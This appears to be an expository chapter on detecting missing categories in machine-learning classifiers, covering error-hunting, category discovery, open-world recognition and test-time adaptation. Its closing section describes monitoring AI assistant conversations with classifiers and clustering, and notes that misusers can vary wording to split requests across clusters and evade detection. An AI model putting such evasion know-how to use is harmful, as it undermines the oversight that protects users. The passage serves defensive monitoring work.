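A few weeks after the site opened, another forum post recorded a strange cloud now called Hanny's Voorwerp. *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014) reports that a systematic search then found more than forty similar clouds. Lukyanenko, Parsons and Wiersma point out that nobody knows how many other discoveries the volunteers missed, or noticed but never posted.

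### Signs of a gap in an ordinary system

Growth in the residual category is the easiest sign of a missing category to collect, since it requires only a count. As long as the threshold stays fixed, the system should wrongly reject known inputs at a fairly steady rate, but a new category stands out against that rate only if it is common. Suppose a system rejects 575 of every 10,000 inputs, and a new kind of scooter then makes up 0.1% of the traffic. If the detector catches 80% of the scooters, rejections rise by 8, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 23 in either direction. Over a million inputs, the scooters add 800 rejections against a chance variation of about 230, so a count over several months can detect scooters that a daily count would miss.

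A dirty lens or a change in the labelling instructions can also make the residual category grow. The counts are worth comparing by camera, place and software version before anyone looks for a new class.

A label that keeps changing is another sign of a missing category, as with the pedestrian in Tempe. Engineers can count the label changes for each object that a camera follows for several seconds, then look at the hundred objects with the most changes. Many will be blurred or half hidden, so the ones in plain view are better candidates for a new category.

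Human corrections are most informative when they are inconsistent. If reviewers change "bicycle" to "pedestrian" for one person on a scooter and "pedestrian" to "bicycle" for the next, both labels probably fit badly. A correction form that offers only the existing classes hides the problem, much as NL Nature's species list led to an otter being recorded as a bat. A "none of these" button with a text box is easy to add, and what people type there, together with their complaints, is the closest equivalent most systems have to Galaxy Zoo's forum.

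### Auditing accepted inputs

These signs come mainly from inputs that caused someone trouble. New kinds of input that resemble known classes often give no such signs, because the system assigns them to a known class with high confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat only when the model's confidence is low.

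Some methods for choosing which examples people should label make missing categories harder to find. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (Lyu and Beksi, 2026) proposes a system that filters out examples that probably belong to unknown classes, so that the labelling budget goes to the known ones. This makes sense for improving the existing classes, but it keeps people from seeing the examples that would reveal a missing one.

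An audit should therefore include a random sample of accepted inputs. If a share $p$ of them is novel, the chance that $n$ random ones include none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that a clean sample still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers check 300 accepted inputs and find nothing novel, the true share of novel inputs could still be about 1%. For a system that accepts a million inputs a day, that is up to 10,000 novel inputs daily. To lower this limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 inputs and find nothing novel. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every novel input. If they would miss half of them, the true share could be about 2% after a check of 300 inputs that finds nothing novel.

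Random sampling is an impractical way to find rare errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) consider a classifier that looks for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in a thousand. Even if the classifier mislabels only 5% of hate speech pages and 5% of harmless pages, reviewers must read about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that it missed, along with about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

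### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. They wanted "unknown unknowns", by which they meant any confident error, including mistakes about known classes. Workers earned up to 50 cents for each error they found, with higher payments for errors the classifier had made more confidently.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the rules right. At first, workers had to wait for other people to judge their pages, so they could not tell whether they were doing well. After the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and claimed that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the job into two tasks, one for each type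 of error, which let them reject irrelevant submissions automatically.

In the final version, 27% of the pages that workers submitted for the hate-speech classifier were errors. Reviewers who checked a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores found errors in 9%. For a classifier of adult content, the error rates were more than 25% for submitted pages and 16% for the sample. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had been 100% confident were harmless.

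The workers were looking for errors, so the 27% does not measure how common errors are. Only a random sample can show that. People also search for what they can imagine. But the errors they found formed patterns regular enough for a new model to learn, which suggests that the classifier had missed whole areas. A missing category would produce similar patterns.

### Searching group by group

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that chooses which of a classifier's confident predictions a person should check. In the paper's example, the dogs in the training pictures are black and the cats are white or brown, so the classifier learns to tell them apart by colour and confidently labels a white dog a cat.

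Their program begins by dividing the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description such as "white, no whiskers". Then it decides, one check at a time, which group the next example should come from. After one check in every group, it picks the group with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the average payoff from group $i$ so far, $N_i$ is the number of checks there and $N$ is the total. (The full version gives older checks less weight, because each error found leaves fewer in the group, and it subtracts the cost of checking from the payoff.) The square root is a bonus for groups that the program knows little about.

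Suppose a person has made 20 checks. Group A has had 10 checks and 4 errors, group B 8 checks and no errors, and group C 2 checks and no errors. The values for A, B and C are 1.17, 0.87 and 1.73, so the program picks group C for the next check. If several more checks there find no errors, group C's bonus shrinks and the program returns to group A.

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the method assumes that errors cluster together and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. If dogs and cats have the same feature vectors, the dogs are spread among the cats and the search does no better than random checks. It therefore makes sense to build the groups from features other than the classifier's own, such as those of a broadly pretrained network.

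*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. Its method learns readable rules that approximate when a model is confident, then gives workers one of these rules to challenge.

### Sorting the candidates into groups

By this stage an organisation has many candidates: rejected inputs, objects with unstable labels, corrected cases and high-confidence errors. *Reason and Discovery* (2025) notes that most open-set methods give everything they reject the same "unknown" label. Somebody has to sort the candidates into kinds to find a missing category.

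Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Category Discovery*, define a task that fits this quite well. Part of a collection has labels, and a program must sort the rest into the known classes and an unspecified set of new ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a vision transformer that learned its features without labels, and adjust its last block on the whole collection. Training pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same picture and pushes different pictures apart. For labelled pictures, it also pulls together pictures of the same class. The total loss is $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{picture}} + \lambda L_{\text{class}}$, with $\lambda = 0.35$.
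2. Estimate the number of classes, $k$. For each value tried, k-means clustering divides all the pictures into $k$ groups, and the program checks how well the groups match the labels on the labelled pictures. If $k$ is too small, cats and trucks share a group. If it is too large, the cats are split between groups and only one of these counts as correct. The program keeps the $k$ with the best match.
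3. Start with one centre for each known class, at the average of its labelled pictures, and place the remaining centres among the unlabelled pictures.
4. Assign every unlabelled picture to its nearest centre, while labelled pictures stay with their own class. Move each centre to the average of its group, and repeat until nothing changes.

A new group has no name, so the evaluation matches groups to true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. The accuracies in the table come from runs in which the program was given the correct number of classes:

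| Collection | True number of classes | Estimated number | Accuracy on known classes | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | 97.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 76.2% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 100 | 109 | 89.8% | 66.3% |
| Birds | 200 | 231 | 56.6% | 48.7% |
| Cars | 196 | 230 | 57.6% | 29.9% |
| Pressed plants (Herbarium 19) | 683 | 520 | 51.0% | 27.0% |

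The estimates were close for everyday objects and off by about 19% on average for the last three collections, whose classes look much more alike.

Later methods do considerably better. *SIEFormer* (2026) reports 63.2% on new birds and 52.1% on new cars. These figures fall only to 61.7% and 51.2% when the method must estimate the number of classes. *Identifying Latent Concepts and Structures for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) reports a peak accuracy of 79.8% on the bird collection.

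### Scores that hide mistakes

Some recent scores are too high because the usual evaluation can rename a classifier's outputs even when their meanings are fixed. Many newer methods train a classifier with one output for each known class, whose meaning is fixed, and spare outputs for new classes. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels 46 pictures of a new class as a known class and puts 44 pictures of that known class in a new group. Only 12 of its answers are right, but the evaluation swaps the two names and counts 90 as right.

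They re-scored seven methods without allowing such swaps. The results for everyday objects hardly changed, but those for plants fell sharply. A method called GET dropped from 41.1% to 17.1% on new plant species, and from first place to fourth. The largest drop was from 38.3% to 12.6%. On birds, GET's score barely changed, from 75.0% to 74.7%.

These classifiers gave many of the new plants the names of known species, a mistake that hides a missing category in a deployed system. Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that several new species already formed distinct clusters in GET's features, despite the wrong labels. Anyone looking for a missing category should therefore examine clusters of features and ignore the labels at first.

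They also proposed extra training that pushes more pictures towards the new groups. It raised GET's accuracy on new plants to 43.9%, but lowered its accuracy on known ones from 78.5% to 63.1%. The training requires a rough idea of how many unlabelled pictures belong to known classes. For another of the methods, accuracy on new plants was 43.6% when the researchers supplied this information and 32.7% when a program estimated it.

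All these tests also contain a far larger share of novel inputs than most systems receive. In the bird collection, two thirds of the unlabelled pictures show new species, with about 30 pictures of each. If only 1% of inputs were novel, k-means would probably use its spare centres to divide the common classes, for example into cats indoors and cats outdoors. Clustering only the candidates should work better than clustering all inputs, because the earlier steps have already raised the share of novel ones.

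### Naming the groups

A language model can suggest what the members of a group have in common. Showing it similar inputs from outside the group helps it find what sets the group apart. For example, "vehicle with wheels" describes scooters but doesn't distinguish them from bicycles. Naming the whole group at once avoids the inconsistent labels that models produce when they name one input at a time. To test a description, an engineer can give it to someone who hasn't seen the group, along with a mix of new members and look-alikes, and ask which ones it fits.

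Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to conversations with the company's AI assistant, Claude. A model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted. Another model turns the summaries into vectors, and k-means clusters them. Claude then reads samples from each cluster, writes a title and a description, and arranges the clusters into broader topics, so nobody has to list the topics beforehand. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

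To protect privacy, Clio prompts the models to leave out personal details and drops clusters that involve too few people. Dropping small clusters also removes any new kind of use that only a handful of people have tried. The categories Clio can find also depend on which questions the summaries answer. If the summaries record only what the user wanted, the clusters cannot reveal a new way in which the assistant fails.

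### Deciding whether a group deserves a class

A clustering program can't determine how narrow a new category should be, because the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Vaze and colleagues note that people could label the same car pictures equally well by manufacturer, model or variant. Their program follows the level of detail in the labels it receives, so it will tend to produce new classes about as narrow as the existing ones.

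Many groups call for something other than a class:

| What reviewers find in the group | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Mostly dark or blurred pictures | Fix the camera, or train on more such pictures |
| Members of an existing class that look unusual | Add them to that class's training examples |
| People disagree about what belongs | Write a definition and test it before training anything |
| A distinct kind that the system would treat like an existing class | Record the difference as a property |
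| A distinct, recurring kind that needs different treatment | Add a class |

Defining a new category can take a lot of work. To define the green peas, Cardamone and colleagues compared about 100 of the volunteers' peas with 10,000 other galaxies and 9,500 quasars (very bright galactic centres) at similar distances. They used the differences to set five limits on an object's colours, then searched the survey's database with these limits and found 251 peas. The survey's software had labelled 215 of them as stars, but the astronomers could still find them because the survey had stored each object's brightness and spectrum regardless of its label.

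The colour limits alone picked out several kinds of object. Without a restriction on distance, they let in 198 more objects, mostly quasars. Of the 112 peas with good enough spectra, 80 were forming stars, 19 were powered by a central black hole, and 13 seemed to be a mixture. The class "green pea" is useful for finding such objects, but an astronomer who studies star formation needs a narrower one.

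Volunteers noticed the peas and gathered examples, and professional astronomers worked out what they were and defined the class. In a company, the people who deal with the inputs every day are likely to notice a gap, but whoever uses the output should decide whether a new class is worth having. An engineer can use a linear probe to test whether the model's features separate the group from its look-alikes. If a new class will affect people outside the company, such as a type of fraud for which accounts are frozen, those people have a reasonable claim to be consulted too.

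### The open-world cycle

Bendale and Boult, who formalised open-world recognition, define it as a repeating cycle. The system labels inputs of known classes and rejects the rest, people label the rejected inputs, as the definition requires, and the system learns the new classes.

Their nearest-non-outlier rule makes adding a class easy. It stores the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and scores an input with features $z$ as

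$$s_k = 1 - \frac{\|Wz - W\mu_k\|}{\tau}$$

leaving out a constant that is the same for every class. The matrix $W$, learned from the initial classes, stretches the features so that distances reflect differences between classes. The system picks the class with the highest score, or rejects the input if no score is above zero, which happens when every class average is at least $\tau$ away. To add a class, it only needs to compute one more average.

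Suppose there is a single feature, with cats averaging 2, trucks averaging 10 and $\tau = 3$. The system accepts values between −1 and 5 as cats and values between 7 and 13 as trucks. Dogs with values around 6 fall between these ranges, so the system rejects them, and people label them and add a class with an average of 6. But the system accepts a dog at 3.5 as a cat, and still does after the update, because 3.5 is 1.5 from the cat average and 2.5 from the dog average. People review only the rejected inputs, so they miss dogs like this one unless they also audit the accepted inputs.

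The update also changes some old decisions. A cat at 4.3 used to get the right label, but it is now closer to the dogs. Before releasing an update, an engineer should therefore measure accuracy on the old classes again and repeat the test with held-out classes. The engineer should also recheck the old training data, because if nobody had a label for dogs, some of the examples labeled "cat" may be dogs.

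### Forgetting the old classes

The nearest-non-outlier rule keeps the features fixed, so an old class can lose inputs only to a new class nearby. Retraining the network on the new class can do more damage, because it changes weights that the old classes also use. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is to mix stored examples of the old classes into the new training data, which is another reason to keep raw inputs.

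*Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) measured accuracy on birds as a network discovered new species in five rounds, without labels for them:

| After round | Original species | Discovered species | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 44.4% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.7% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 39.4% | 58.8% |

The overall figure makes the forgetting look worse than it was, because the test included a growing share of discovered species, on which accuracy was lower. Judging from the averages, they made up about a sixth of the test pictures after the first round and half after the fifth. Even if accuracy on both groups had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have dropped to about 66%. Accuracy on the original species still fell nine points, which is serious for a system that people already rely on, though an older method, MetaGCD, lost 20 points over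 the same rounds. Human labels should help most with the discovered species, because the network had to learn those from its own guesses.

### Models that adapt on live data

Test-time adaptation skips the human step and updates a system on the inputs it receives, usually to cope with covariate shift, such as fog or a noisy camera. A simple method, Tent, adjusts the network to make its predictions on each new batch more confident. This can help the network recognize a car in fog, but when the input is a new kind of vehicle, it trains the network to be more confident in a wrong label.

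Newer methods try to filter out unknown classes before they update. In June 2026, Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested how well the filters work. Half of each batch came from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and half were house numbers, all with added noise, blur or similar damage:

| Method | Unknown inputs filtered out | Known inputs accepted and labelled correctly |
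|---|---|---|
| Tent (no filter) | 0% | 85.3% |
| SAR | 9.0% | 81.9% |
| OSTTA | 52.6% | 52.0% |
| SoTTA | 68.0% | 61.4% |
| UniEnt | 77.0% | 68.5% |

Even the best filter let through almost a quarter of the house numbers, which look nothing like the known classes. The comparison is a little unfair to SAR, because its designers did not build it for unknown classes and advise against the type of network used here.

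On ImageNet, the unknown classes resembled known ones. With half of each batch unknown, every method on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The images were badly corrupted, and the network did no better before it adapted, so adaptation did not originally cause the low scores. But when every input in a batch was unknown, the networks tended to become more confident about those inputs as they adapted, though the average change was small compared with its variation.

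Li and Shelhamer replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that all the outputs could be low at once. On the house numbers, this raised Tent's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.83 with almost no loss of accuracy.

A newer method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.96 in a similar test with house numbers. It scored only 0.64 when the unknown classes came from the same collections as the known ones, but this was still the best score among the methods compared.

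Adaptation can also hide signs of a missing category. If a network grows more confident about a new kind of vehicle, it rejects fewer of them, and the residual category shrinks even though the vehicles keep coming. An engineer can guard against this by running a frozen copy of the original network alongside the adapting one and counting rejections from both. Hu and colleagues' method already keeps such a copy for part of its novelty score.

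Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to sorting live inputs into new groups. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) describes a method that takes 60 to 76 milliseconds per batch of 128 pictures, while most of the adaptation methods in its comparison take about a second or more. A fast method can still form bad groups, so it should propose new classes for people to approve.

### Monitoring an AI system with an incomplete list

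Companies that run AI assistants often monitor them with classifiers that flag conversations under a fixed list of problems, such as fraud or threats. A new kind of misuse or assistant failure fits no category on the list. If the classifiers don't flag it, it stays among the ordinary conversations, which reviewers seldom look at.

Clustering can expose some of these gaps. Anthropic compared Clio's clusters with the flags from its existing classifiers and found that the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests. They had also raised false alarms, for example about job seekers who uploaded their own CVs. Clusters of very similar requests also led Anthropic to a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although the individual conversations did not look suspicious.

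In all these examples, the behaviour was frequent and left traces in the text. A harm that appears only after the conversation, such as when somebody follows bad advice a week later, leaves nothing in the log to cluster. Complaints and follow-up interviews are more likely to uncover it. A single catastrophic case doesn't form a cluster either. If a language model writes the summaries, it may overlook the same things as the assistant, especially if both are versions of one model. People can partly check for this by reading some of the original conversations.

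Someone trying to avoid detection can also vary the wording so that related requests fall into different clusters. Reviewers can still use random sampling to put an upper limit on how common such harm is, but only if a careful reader could spot it in a single conversation. If they read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find no unlisted kind of harm, they can estimate that it occurs in less than about 0.1% of such conversations.
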